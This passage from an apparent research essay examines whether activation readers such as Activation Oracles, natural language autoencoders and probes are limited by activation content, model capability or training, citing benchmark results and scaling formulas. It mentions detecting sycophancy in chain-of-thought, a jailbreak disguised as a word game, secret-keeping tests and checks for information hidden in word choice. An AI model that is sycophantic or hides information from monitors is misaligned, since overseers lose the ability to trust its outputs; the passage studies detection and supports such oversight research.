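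This definition makes a capability limit precise. Let V_small and V_large be the sets of all readers that training could produce from a small and a large underlying model. If V_large includes everything in V_small, the large model's lowest possible penalty is no higher than the small model's, and it may be lower. The definition uses the best reader in each set, whether or not anyone has managed to train it, so it leaves out the training limit. The penalty of an actual trained reader is only an upper bound on the lowest possible penalty for its set.

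Xu and colleagues prove this ordering for the penalties but not for the usable information. A larger model may also predict better without activations, for example because it knows which foods are popular in which countries. The usable information it gets from the activations could then shrink even as its answers improve. When the auditor already has the text, the relevant measure is how much the activations add to it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that measures the usable information in one variable beyond what another provides. The text-only control approximates this for a reader's accuracy.

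### What a probe result establishes

A probe is a practical way to estimate usable information for a small set of predictors. If a linear probe predicts a property well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property that a weighted sum can recover. If a reader does badly on the same activations where the probe succeeds, the reader is limited by its capability or its training. The probe's success doesn't show that the target model uses the information, and the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property.

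A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. In the invented example, a linear probe would find nothing even though the activation fully determines the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the general point that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information but low usable information. A probe may also fail because it has too little training data. Xu and colleagues show that the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The error is larger for more flexible sets of predictors.

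A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can find nonlinear patterns, but it may also compute something the target never did. In the example, it could learn to multiply the two numbers and correctly report whether the user and the model agree. This would show that the activation contained both opinions, but not that the target had compared them. A reader's success raises the same doubt, especially if the reader is large, because a language model is far more flexible than any ordinary probe.

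A probe trains on labelled examples of the property it will be tested on, whereas a general reader often has not been trained on that property. A probe's lead over an untrained or general reader may therefore come from those labels. Fine-tuning the reader on the same examples removes this advantage.

### Activation Oracles on PersonaQA

The Activation Oracles' scores on PersonaQA, about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, are hard to interpret without an independent estimate of what the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version of PersonaQA, in which names give no clue to the facts. The target model's prompt was only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the oracle had been trained only on the original model's activations.

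Untrained readers scored about 5% on the open models, but they may have done so without extracting anything. Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so a reader that always gave one of these values would score 3% to 5%, and one that always gave the most common value could score more. A second version of the test, which uses yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, provides better evidence that the trained oracles extract something. They clearly beat the untrained readers on it for all four models.

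An accuracy of 14% could mean that the reader missed facts in the activations or that few of the facts were there. The natural comparison is a linear probe trained on the same activations, but Karvonen and colleagues couldn't train one because three to five people per value are too few to learn from.

They refer instead to a probe that Li and colleagues trained on a related dataset. It had 200 invented people and at most ten possible values per attribute. The probe learned from activations for 160 of the people and was tested on the other 40, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

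| Attribute | Linear probe | Trained reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18% | 20% | 18% |
| Food | 38% | 25% | 35% |
| Drink | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Music genre | 20% | 23% | 47% |
| Sport | 25% | 15% | 34% |
| Board game | 20% | 28% | 43% |
| Average | 25% | 24% | 35% |

The probe's average of 25% is not an upper limit for this dataset, because training on more people might have raised it. With 160 people and ten values, the probe had only about 16 people per value from which to learn a pattern across thousands of numbers. The score is still modest, since guessing among ten equally common values would give 10%.

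Patchscopes averaged ten points more than the probe, but this doesn't show that the activations held more information. Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer, and the model it used had itself learned the facts about these people. When Li and colleagues gave Patchscopes activations from a target model that had never learned those facts, it still averaged 37%. The trained reader's 24% is suspect for the same reason. The probe had no such knowledge of the 40 people in its test, so its score is better evidence of what the activations contain.

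The target's own answers are another possible reference. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, so their weights stored most of the facts. But a model can store a fact without retrieving it every time it reads a name. It may retrieve a person's favourite sport only after the question mentions sport, and the prompt that supplied the activations mentioned none of the attributes.

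The targets answered yes-or-no questions with about 55% accuracy, which is near chance. That figure can't serve as a ceiling either, because the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on these questions than the targets whose activations they read. The activations must have contained some information that the targets didn't use when answering in that format.

The shortfall of the open-model oracles therefore has no single explanation. The table shows how the missing 86 points would divide under three assumptions about the best accuracy that a reader without prior knowledge of these people could reach:

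| Assumed ceiling | Basis for the assumption | Missing from the activations | Missed by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | The oracle already extracts everything | 86 points | 0 points |
| 25% | The probe on the related dataset | 75 points | 11 points |
| 80% | The target's answers to open questions | 20 points | 66 points |

The published results don't rule out any of these rows. Even if the last row were correct, the 66 points would still have to be divided between the reader's capability and its training. Haiku's higher score doesn't help choose between them, because both the target and the training differed.

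A dataset with more people and fewer values per attribute would allow a proper probe for each target. Researchers could also take activations after the target has processed a question about the attribute, when it is more likely to have retrieved the answer. If the oracle's accuracy then rose sharply with no further training, the original activations probably lacked the facts.

### Hard questions about a model's reasoning

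Probes are easier to train when researchers can generate thousands of labelled examples. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, did this for nine tasks about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They looked for questions that GPT-5.2 answered poorly from the written reasoning when the test material differed from the examples used to tune it. The tasks include predicting whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning, whether it agrees with a user out of sycophancy, and whether its answer is unusual for the question. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, which also presents nine such tasks, reports that human reviewers and carefully prompted frontier models often did no better than chance.

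Ivanova and colleagues label their examples in a way that removes one source of unavoidable error. Language models usually choose their next words partly at random. If a model has a 60% chance of naming a number up to 50, no reader of its activations can predict with more than 60% accuracy whether it will. The team therefore sampled many continuations of each unfinished chain of thought. For the task of predicting when Qwen stops reasoning, they labelled an example "yes" if it stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 of 50 continuations. They labelled it "no" if at least 45 continuations ran for more than 200 tokens, and discarded the rest. The remaining examples have stable outcomes, though a single activation may still not encode them.

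The study's main score is the share of positive cases correctly identified multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified. Random guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering "yes" gives zero. The study compared GPT-5.2 with several kinds of probe and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

On the stopping task, all the probes reached an AUC above 0.90 on maths puzzles, even when they had been trained on other subjects. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that a reader would have missed if it failed on this task. But the word-frequency classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2, so much of the signal was also in the text.

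A linear probe for sycophancy scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas like those in its training data. On a different task, judging whether comments were sarcastic, the probes fell to chance on the main score. Ivanova and colleagues warn that the sycophancy label partly tracks uncertainty, because Qwen was more likely to follow the user's suggestion when it was unsure. A measure of Qwen's uncertainty alone reached an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task. A successful probe could therefore be detecting uncertainty, so its score does not prove that the activations represent sycophancy.

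What the activations contain may limit performance on the task about unusual answers. Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41. The team says the signal may be too subtle for current methods, or the model's internal state may not distinguish usual from unusual reasoning in any learnable way. The second possibility is plausible because the label depends on how other runs of the same question ended, and representing those outcomes has no obvious use within a single run.

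Bauer and colleagues fine-tuned oracles on these tasks, which largely removes the probes' advantage of having labelled examples. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. If a model with billions of parameters gets no more from an activation than a weighted sum does, one natural reading is that both have extracted all the information there. In that case, a larger underlying model would not help.

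However, the same training data may have limited both the oracle and the probe. On the sycophancy task, for instance, both could learn to detect uncertainty and then fail on the same examples. The oracle may also have learned a simple linear rule because that was easiest, leaving a nonlinear signal unused. Some of the test sets are also small. The stopping task has 58 test examples, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of nearly five points, and a modest lead for the oracle could easily look like a tie.

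On the tasks where probes did well, the tie does show that the underlying model was capable enough to recover the linearly accessible information once it was suitably trained. Repeating the experiment with oracles of several sizes would be more informative. If all of them tied with the probe, a shortage of content or labelled data would become a more likely explanation. If the largest beat the probe, that would show that the activations held more than the probe could use.

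### A gain from 83% to 86%

The same uncertainty applies to the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, whose accuracy on a classification test rose by only three points during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left open whether the small gain was due to missing information, a noisy test or the difficulty of putting the answer into words.

How small the gain looks depends on the highest accuracy any reader could reach. If missing information and noisy scoring limit every reader to 88%, training gained three of the five available points, or 60%. If a perfect reader could reach 100%, training gained only 18% of the available points. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the autoencoder was near its limit.

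The full text probably contains the answers, but a single activation from it may not. A linear probe on the same activations would help settle this. A score of 97% would show that the activations contain more than the descriptions conveyed, while 86% would make it more likely that the information is missing, although the activations could still encode it nonlinearly.

Even if a probe scored 97%, the verbaliser might still be capable of expressing the answer. It isn't given the test question, so it may leave out the relevant property in favour of details that help more with reconstruction. When the test uses named categories, which are easy to put into words, researchers could give the same activations to a question-answering reader built from the same model and ask it for the category. If that reader matched the probe, it would show that the underlying model could express the answer, and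 that the autoencoder scored lower because of what its training rewarded it for describing.

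## What better training gains with the same underlying model

A trained reader's accuracy is only a lower bound on what its underlying model can achieve. Suppose a reader scores a, and a new recipe gets a higher score a′ from the same underlying model, with the same activations and questions. The model's ceiling a_U must then be at least a′, so

a_U − a ≥ a′ − a

At least a′ − a of the first reader's shortfall was therefore due to training. The argument fails if the new recipe also gives the reader more activations, which changes the information available to it, or if it only makes the reader better at guessing. The improvement must also be larger than the noise in the test.

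### More varied training data

Karvonen and colleagues trained Activation Oracles on three mixtures of data: the LatentQA data alone, the LatentQA data plus yes-or-no classification questions, and a full mixture that also included predicting nearby tokens. They tested these oracles and untrained models on 12 combinations of underlying model and test. The full mixture gave the best result in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

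Each larger mixture also contained more examples, so the team separated variety from quantity by training two more oracles on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples each. The first saw only LatentQA and classification examples. The second saw all three kinds, with token predictions making up 60% of the total. The second did better on most tests, even though only 160,000 of its examples were in question-and-answer form. An oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall. Variety and quantity therefore both helped, and training on 400,000 examples had not reached the limit of what an oracle built on Qwen3-8B could do.

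The benefit of additional training data differed between models. On the secret-keeping tests, which used Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, oracles trained only on LatentQA data already roughly matched the best earlier methods that use model internals. On Qwen3-8B, the additional data improved the Taboo and PersonaQA scores much more. A comparison of these underlying models after training on LatentQA alone would partly reflect how well each one generalizes from narrow data.

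On PersonaQA, training on the full mixture nearly tripled the open models' accuracy, whereas the 70B oracle had no clear advantage over the smaller ones, perhaps because the activations held too few facts. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the choice of mixture made no measurable difference. Its oracles may already have extracted all they could, or the added data may have taught them nothing relevant to the test.

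### Sensitivity to the learning rate

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can matter as much as the data. In the User Gender test, an oracle built from Gemma-2-9B has to report whether a fine-tuned target treats the user as male or female. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on the LatentQA data alone with several learning rates. The best rate gave 91% accuracy and the second best 65%. Guessing would get about half right, so the chance-adjusted scores are 0.82 and 0.30. The underlying model, the data and the activations were the same both times.

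A researcher who had tried only the second learning rate could have concluded that a nine-billion-parameter model can barely read this property. Comparisons across model sizes, such as the one Meng and colleagues made with feature describers, can lead to the same mistake, because the best learning rate often changes with model size.

Searching for good training settings, such as the learning rate, also takes more compute for large models. Training one oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours, on newer GPUs, for Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers with a fixed budget will tend to tune their largest readers least, which makes size look less useful than it is. Training on varied data may reduce this problem, since oracles trained only on LatentQA were more sensitive to these settings.

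### A better recipe for Qwen3-8B

*Building Better Activation Oracles* gives the most detailed set of recipe changes. Bauer and colleagues modified the original Activation Oracle recipe step by step, using 50 million training tokens in every run, and raised the chance-adjusted AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435.

New conversational data gave the largest single improvement. Bauer and colleagues suspect that many LatentQA questions ask for prompt details that can't be retrieved from the activations. A reader can only lower its training loss on such questions by guessing, so training on them may teach it to invent answers or keep them vague. The LatentQA questions also concern the user's instructions rather than the target's own reasoning.

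To make the replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each of the target's chains of thought in two. It then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions rewards text inversion less.

Bauer and colleagues also replaced the text used for token prediction with chains of thought generated by the target. Much of the original text came from web pages, where a reader can often predict the next words from the preceding ones without learning anything about the target's reasoning. The researchers also moved from activations at half depth to a layer at 62% of the model's depth, then to five neighbouring layers around it. Finally, they doubled the strength of the injection.

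They measured most of these changes separately as well as in combination. The table compares the separate gains with the total improvement of 0.191:

| Change | Gain in AObench score | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| New conversational data | 0.066 | 35% |
| Activations from five later layers | 0.05 | 26% |
| Text generated by the target | 0.030 | 16% |
| Stronger injection and combined effects | 0.045 | 24% |

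The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. The layers row assumes that 0.05 is the whole gain over the original layer. If that gain is in addition to the 0.025 from moving to the single later layer, layers account for 39% of the total and the remainder falls to 10%. The target also generated the text in the conversational data, so the effect of that data overlaps with that of the new token-prediction text.

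Changing the layers gave the reader more activations, and different ones, which may have contained more of the answers. The gain from that change is therefore not good evidence of untapped capability in Qwen3-8B. The remaining improvement, between 0.116 and 0.141, came from better training on comparable inputs and is still well over half of the total.

### Why the improvement might be marginal

The new recipe raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, an increase of 78%, yet Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains "marginal" and say that the oracle mainly became more pleasant to use. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile given that the recipe closed about a quarter of the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1.

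AObench rewards good answering habits as well as extraction. One test scores how specific an answer is, and an oracle can improve on it by committing to a concrete answer. The adjusted score on this test rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Adding the new conversational data at first made the oracle hallucinate more, because the oracle made more claims that could be wrong. Apart from that setback, the score for avoiding hallucinations rose steadily, from 68.8% to 84.6%. Doubling the injection strength hardly changed the overall benchmark score but raised the hallucination score from 79% to 85%.

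However, better-behaved answers don't explain all of the improvement. The new oracle did better on most of the individual tests, and no single test accounted for the overall gain. It also did considerably better on a test that checks whether its answers differ meaningfully when identical tokens come from different contexts. It must therefore be using more of the earlier context that the activations carry.

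The original oracle may have failed to extract an answer, or extracted it and expressed it vaguely. Qwen3-8B could do better in either case, so the distinction matters little to whether the model had reached its ceiling. But an improvement that comes from making vague answers specific is weaker evidence of how much more information a still better training recipe could extract, because that kind of improvement ends once the answers are clear.

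### How much data a reader needs

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, studied the amount of training data more closely, using a reader with a bottleneck. An encoder first reduces each activation a to a few concepts:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

W_enc contains one direction for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector. A decoder, a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter, receives these vectors and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

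Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to read the activations of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They cut web texts into three consecutive 16-token pieces. The target processed the first two, and the decoder had to predict the third from the encoded activations of the second. They repeated this training with budgets of 9 to 144 million tokens, then fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user.

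One of their plateaus was a training problem. In a run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. Between 36 and 72 million tokens, the concepts' interpretability stopped improving and their coverage of user attributes declined. The team then added a loss term that moves inactive concepts near the current activation even closer to it. With this term, more than 90% of the concepts stayed active, and both interpretability and coverage kept rising with more data.

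A second plateau appeared at around 100 million tokens. To find its cause, Huang and colleagues trained several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same texts. An ordinary SAE that rebuilt activations with 50 active features kept improving and overtook the concept decoder. SAEs trained to preserve the target's output probabilities levelled off just as the concept decoder did. The team suspects that predicting text is too easy to keep providing a useful training signal. This explanation seems more likely than a limit on the decoder's language ability, because the plateau also occurred in SAEs that had no trained decoder.

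These two measures describe the encoder's concepts, but the decoder's answers also improved with more training data, sometimes abruptly. In one test, a jailbreak prompt disguised a harmful request as a word game between three characters, and the decoder had to say what the target model was thinking about. It recognised the harmful request at a noticeable rate only after about 72 million training tokens. Someone testing it after 36 million tokens could easily have blamed its failure on the limits of an eight-billion-parameter model.

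The bottleneck also limited the decoder in that test. Removing it and giving the trained decoder the full activations more than tripled the success rate, even though the decoder had never received such inputs in training. Without the bottleneck, the decoder has the same architecture and underlying model as a LatentQA reader that Huang and colleagues trained on the same data. Because of how it was trained, it did substantially better than that reader on the jailbreaks and somewhat better at revealing that the target had used a secret hint. Huang and colleagues think the bottleneck may force the decoder to attend to finer details.

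They also varied the rank of the LoRA add-on, which controls how many weights training can adjust, and found no clear trend in how interpretable the concepts were. That experiment used 18 million tokens and did not measure the quality of the answers, so a higher rank might still improve them.

### Reconstruction training and false claims

Natural language autoencoders learn by rebuilding activations, so they can continue to train without any labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps s:

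FVE(s) ≈ c + k · log₁₀ s

Each tenfold increase in training therefore adds about the same amount, k. In an invented example, FVE rises from 0.5 after 100 steps to 0.6 after 1,000, and reaches 0.7 only after 10,000. On a graph with a linear horizontal axis, this curve seems to level off almost from the start, even though it has no ceiling. The pattern must eventually stop because FVE can't exceed 1, but a flattening curve doesn't show that the underlying model's capability is the limit.

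Part of the rise in FVE from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 came from the reconstructor, which was trained at the same time as the verbaliser. A better reconstructor can rebuild an activation more accurately from the same description. The verbaliser's descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though some of these improvements were small.

The two models could also have raised FVE by encoding information in word choice or sentence order rather than in what the text means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Most of the gain therefore comes from the meaning of the text.

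The rate of false claims, however, stayed roughly flat throughout. Reconstruction training only discourages a false claim if the claim makes the activation harder to rebuild, and many false claims seem to make it easier. So the flat rate doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying models can't describe activations more accurately.

A verbaliser's description of a text about Korean historical records, for example, included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. The name still points the reconstructor towards the right country, period and subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. These differences were noisy, so the extra reward for a particular true claim over a plausible invention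 may often be too weak to learn from.

One would therefore expect this objective to produce a flat rate of false claims even if the model could be more accurate. Similarly, writing quality declined during training because nothing in the reward directly favours good writing. The hallucination scores of the improved Activation Oracles suggest that changes to the training recipe can reduce false claims without a larger model, but those oracles answer questions, and the two kinds of reader may respond differently to training.

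### Training a reader to write examples

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, changed the objective more radically. Their reader does not describe a vector. It writes a passage that would produce a similar vector in the target. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. For an input vector v and a passage x, the score is

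s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the target's activation at token t of the passage. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The target itself supplies the score, so training needs neither labelled answers nor a second model that learns to rebuild activations. Anyone can check a passage afterwards by running it through the target.

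The team built one such reader from Qwen3.6-27B, training it first on eight million pairs of vectors and texts and then with 300 steps of reinforcement learning. They gave it the activation from a passage about a woman who stops receiving letters after a telegram and keeps a ration book in the drawer that once held a man's photograph. The reader produced text about someone who never came back from "the war", although the passage doesn't mention a war.

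The trained reader's best of eight passages scored an average of 0.82 on activations from texts it had not seen, after correcting for the component that all activations share. Untrained Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.19 with the same injected activations, barely above the 0.18 it scored without any information about the activation. Almost all of the useful performance therefore came from training, although the underlying model must have been capable of learning the task.

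De Schamphelaere and colleagues also compared their reader with a natural language autoencoder built from the same model and reading the same layer. In one test, a judge had to identify the concept behind a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the others, the readers had to name something the target's prompt left unstated. For example, when the prompt was a question about which state flag shows the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair", the reader had to mention a bear.

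| Test | MAEM | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of steering vectors | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Personality traits of steering vectors | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Unstated concept in a passage | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Unstated intermediate fact | 50.0% | 81.5% |

The autoencoder scored 81.5% on the last test, so a reader built from Qwen3.6-27B can score above 50% with these activations. Part of the difference arises because the autoencoder's texts contain about four times as many tokens, which gives them more chances to include the right word. With a judge and a correction for false matches, the autoencoder scored 70.7% and the other reader 51.1%, still a gap of nearly 20 points. The two readers also differed in their training data and number of trainable weights, so the training objective may not be the only cause.

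The reader's failures suggest where training might stop helping. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave it the directions of 512 SAE features and asked for passages that would activate them. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 passages succeeded. Features for the position of text in lists and tables were much harder than features for topics. The features could be activated, since a language model that could read examples from a corpus wrote suitable passages.

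The team conjectures that some directions don't specify the context in which their features become active. If so, every reader that receives only the direction will do poorly on those features, and neither better training nor a larger underlying model would remove this content limit. If the conjecture is right, Activation Oracles and autoencoders should also have high failure rates on the same features, but the team has not yet tested this.

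Another weakness is that the passages written for one feature tend to resemble each other, so descriptions based on them are too narrow. These descriptions correctly matched only 38% of the texts that activate a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus examples. The training objective doesn't reward variety, and the team suggests adding a term that does.

All these results come from a single reader and a single target. They show that a new objective can change what a 27-billion-parameter model extracts, but they include no comparison between model sizes.

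### When a new recipe fails

If a new training recipe extracts more from the same underlying model, that proves the earlier recipe left something unused. A failed attempt proves much less, because another recipe might still work. Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination and vagueness by training their oracle on pairs of better and worse answers, but training was unstable and the oracle often collapsed into repetitive output. They also tried reinforcement learning with a judge that scored answers for accuracy, specificity and insight, which raised some scores and lowered others.

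They blame much of the difficulty on the judge's unreliability. An oracle can't learn to distinguish answers that receive the same reward, however capable its underlying model is. Their attempts to train on one task at a time failed because the oracle forgot the tasks missing from the current stage. They suggest mixing in at least 10% other data to prevent this.

Training loss can mislead in the opposite direction, by continuing to fall while test scores stay flat. Loss on token prediction falls very predictably with more data, but Bauer and colleagues warn that the oracle may only be learning surface patterns of text. Most of the oracle's improvement on the tests came within the first tenth of training. When loss and test scores diverge like this, the training task may be a poor match for the test.

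A technique can also work in one training recipe and fail in another. Bauer and colleagues found that replacing a token's embedding with the activation made their Qwen3-8B oracles significantly worse in every run where they tried it, though they ran no formal comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this kind of replacement successfully in their autoencoders.

A training recipe does not necessarily help models of different sizes equally. Doubling the training data improved Meng and colleagues' 4B and 27B feature describers but not the 1B one. A comparison using the smaller dataset would have underestimated the larger models' advantage, even though all three had trained on the same amount of data.

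## Deciding which limit binds

To find out what limits a new reader, its builders have to vary the reader's size, the target and the training in combination. In a crossed design, they train every size of reader on every target, with several amounts of data. Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point can mislead, because the effect of each may depend on the others. For example, doubling the training data helped the larger feature describers but not the smallest.

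### Crossing readers with targets

The builders first fix the task: the questions, the layer and token positions that supply the activations, the scoring rule and the judge. They also choose the controls: a text-only model of each size, each trained reader run without activations, and a linear probe on each target's activations. If they made these choices after seeing the results, they could end up with whichever test happened to show the largest effect of model size.

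The readers should come from one model family with a wide range of sizes. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used Qwen3 for this reason. Qwen3's dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and newer Qwen releases don't cover the same sizes.

Suppose the builders save activations from three targets and train readers of six sizes on each. Comparing the six readers of one target shows the effect of reader size, and comparing readers of the same size across targets shows how much the target matters. Self-reading studies cover only the pairs in which reader and target match. In a crossed design like this, every reader should receive activations through a trained projection, even when it is a copy of the target, because otherwise the copies get an advantage unrelated to size. The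 projections also have to be good, since a poor one limited the 70B reader of an 8B target.

Meng and colleagues filled in two of the missing pairs. They took their best 27B describer, which had trained only on features from its own model, and gave it features from the 1B and 4B models. An affine map, fitted on unlabelled web text, converted the directions into the 27B model's coordinates. The table compares its agreement with the Neuronpedia labels to that of describers built from the smaller models themselves:

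| Features and describer | Standard test | Strict test | Low-index test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B features, 1B describer | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| 1B features, 27B describer | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| 4B features, 4B describer | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| 4B features, 27B describer | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

The 27B describer scored 52.3% on the standard test with its own model's features but 18.2% with the 1B model's features, hardly better than the 1B describer. If limited capability were the main reason for the 1B describer's low score, a much larger model should do far better on the same features. Much of the gap between model sizes when each model describes its own features could therefore come from the features and their labels.

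However, the map probably loses information. On the 4B model's features, the larger describer did worse than the smaller one, so translation must have hurt more than the extra capability helped. On the 1B model's features, the two effects may have roughly cancelled. Fine-tuning the 27B describer on translated features would reduce the harm from translation and give a fairer test.

### Training each size fairly

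At each size, the builders train readers on several amounts of data, such as 60,000, 250,000 and a million examples. More examples also mean more training steps. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of more steps, the builders can compare two passes through a smaller dataset with one pass through twice as many examples. If the two readers do equally well, the smaller dataset only needed more steps. This comparison works for a few repeats at most. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss on held-out examples began to rise after about two passes.

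Each amount of data needs its own training run. Most recipes lower the learning rate gradually during training, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that results got noticeably worse when the learning rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the training. An early checkpoint from a long run therefore makes a small dataset look less useful than it is, which exaggerates the benefit of adding data.

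The builders also have to tune the learning rate at each size. O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets. The best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and using that rate throughout raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats. But at 0.003, the larger models tended to become unstable first. These were ordinary text tasks, while a reader also has to learn to use injected vectors. The builders could start from 0.001, but they should test higher and lower rates at every size and extend the range if the best rate is at its edge.

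Comparisons between training methods need the same care. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a prompt-safety classifier, using 15 random seeds for each. At the learning rates chosen in advance, LoRA scored 3.4 percentage points below its result at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points below its own best. Without tuning, LoRA would have looked worse than it is. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that several variants of LoRA reached about the same accuracy once each had a tuned learning rate, although one needed a rate more than ten times lower than standard LoRA's.

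Builders who use LoRA to save compute should compare it with full fine-tuning at one or two reader sizes. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the capacity of the weights LoRA adds. At the same rank, LoRA adds fewer weights to a smaller model, so a small reader might run out of this added capacity first and seem to have reached its capability limit. Fully fine-tuning the smallest reader takes little compute and would help check for this.

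In 72 matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning always reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The difference in loss shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. Using LoRA at every size would therefore slightly exaggerate the benefit of size.

Finally, the builders repeat each configuration with several random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging three runs of each configuration reduces that error to 1.6 points. Extra seeds don't reduce the noise from a small test, but adding questions does.

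### A formula for size and data

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula that relates their loss to both size and data. Applied to a reader's error rate, the formula is

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters in the reader's underlying model and D is the amount of the reader's training data. The builders estimate the other five quantities from their results. For a fair fit, they should first choose the best training settings for each pair of N and D, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does.

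Hoffmann and colleagues derive the formula by splitting the loss into three parts. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters. B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on limited data. For a reader with a fixed target, these parts roughly correspond to the content, capability and training limits.

In an invented example, let E = 0.10, A = 0.40 and B = 0.20, with both exponents equal to 0.5. N is in billions of parameters and D is in units of 100,000 examples. The formula gives these error rates:

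| Training data | 1B reader | 4B reader | 16B reader | Unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 examples (D = 1) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.6 million examples (D = 16) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With 100,000 examples, the error falls from 0.70 to 0.50 to 0.40 and flattens towards 0.30. With 16 times as much data, it flattens towards 0.15, so a researcher with only the first results would be wrong to conclude that no reader can get below 30% error on this task. Limited training data accounts for 0.20 of the apparent floor of 0.30, or two-thirds of it.

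The example also shows that the main limit can differ between readers. With 100,000 examples, limited size adds 0.40 to the 1B reader's error, twice as much as limited data. For the 16B reader, size adds only 0.10, while data still adds 0.20. Quadrupling the 16B reader's size would reduce its error by 0.05, while quadrupling its training data would reduce it by 0.10 for about the same compute. With 1.6 million examples, limited data adds only 0.05 to the 16B reader's error, so size becomes the larger limit.

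### What the constant E includes

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited reader and unlimited data. It comes partly from information missing from the activations and partly from wrong labels in the test. If 8% of the labels in the invented example were wrong, missing information would account for only 0.02 of E. Neither a larger reader nor more training data reduces either part, so the formula can't be used to separate them.

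The builders can estimate the share due to bad labels by checking a random sample of the test by hand. They can also give the reader activations from more layers or token positions while keeping the questions the same. If E then falls, the original activations probably lacked some of the information. Errors that appear in both the training and test labels are harder to detect, because a reader can learn to reproduce them and the test then counts its wrong answers as correct.

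E also includes any flaw in the training recipe that more data doesn't fix, such as an injection step that discards the activation's length. A better recipe could lower E or change the terms for size and data, so the terms fitted for one recipe can overestimate the true content and capability limits.

In self-reading, the target changes with N, so no single value of E applies to the whole curve. With the crossed design, the builders can fit a separate E for each target.

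### How far to trust the fit

The additive formula is one of several possibilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared it with a multiplicative one:

error = E + A/(N^α · D^β)

Under this formula, an unlimited reader reaches an error of E with any amount of training data. Too little data would raise the error of every finite reader but would not create a plateau above E. The same flattening curve can therefore support different conclusions under different formulas.

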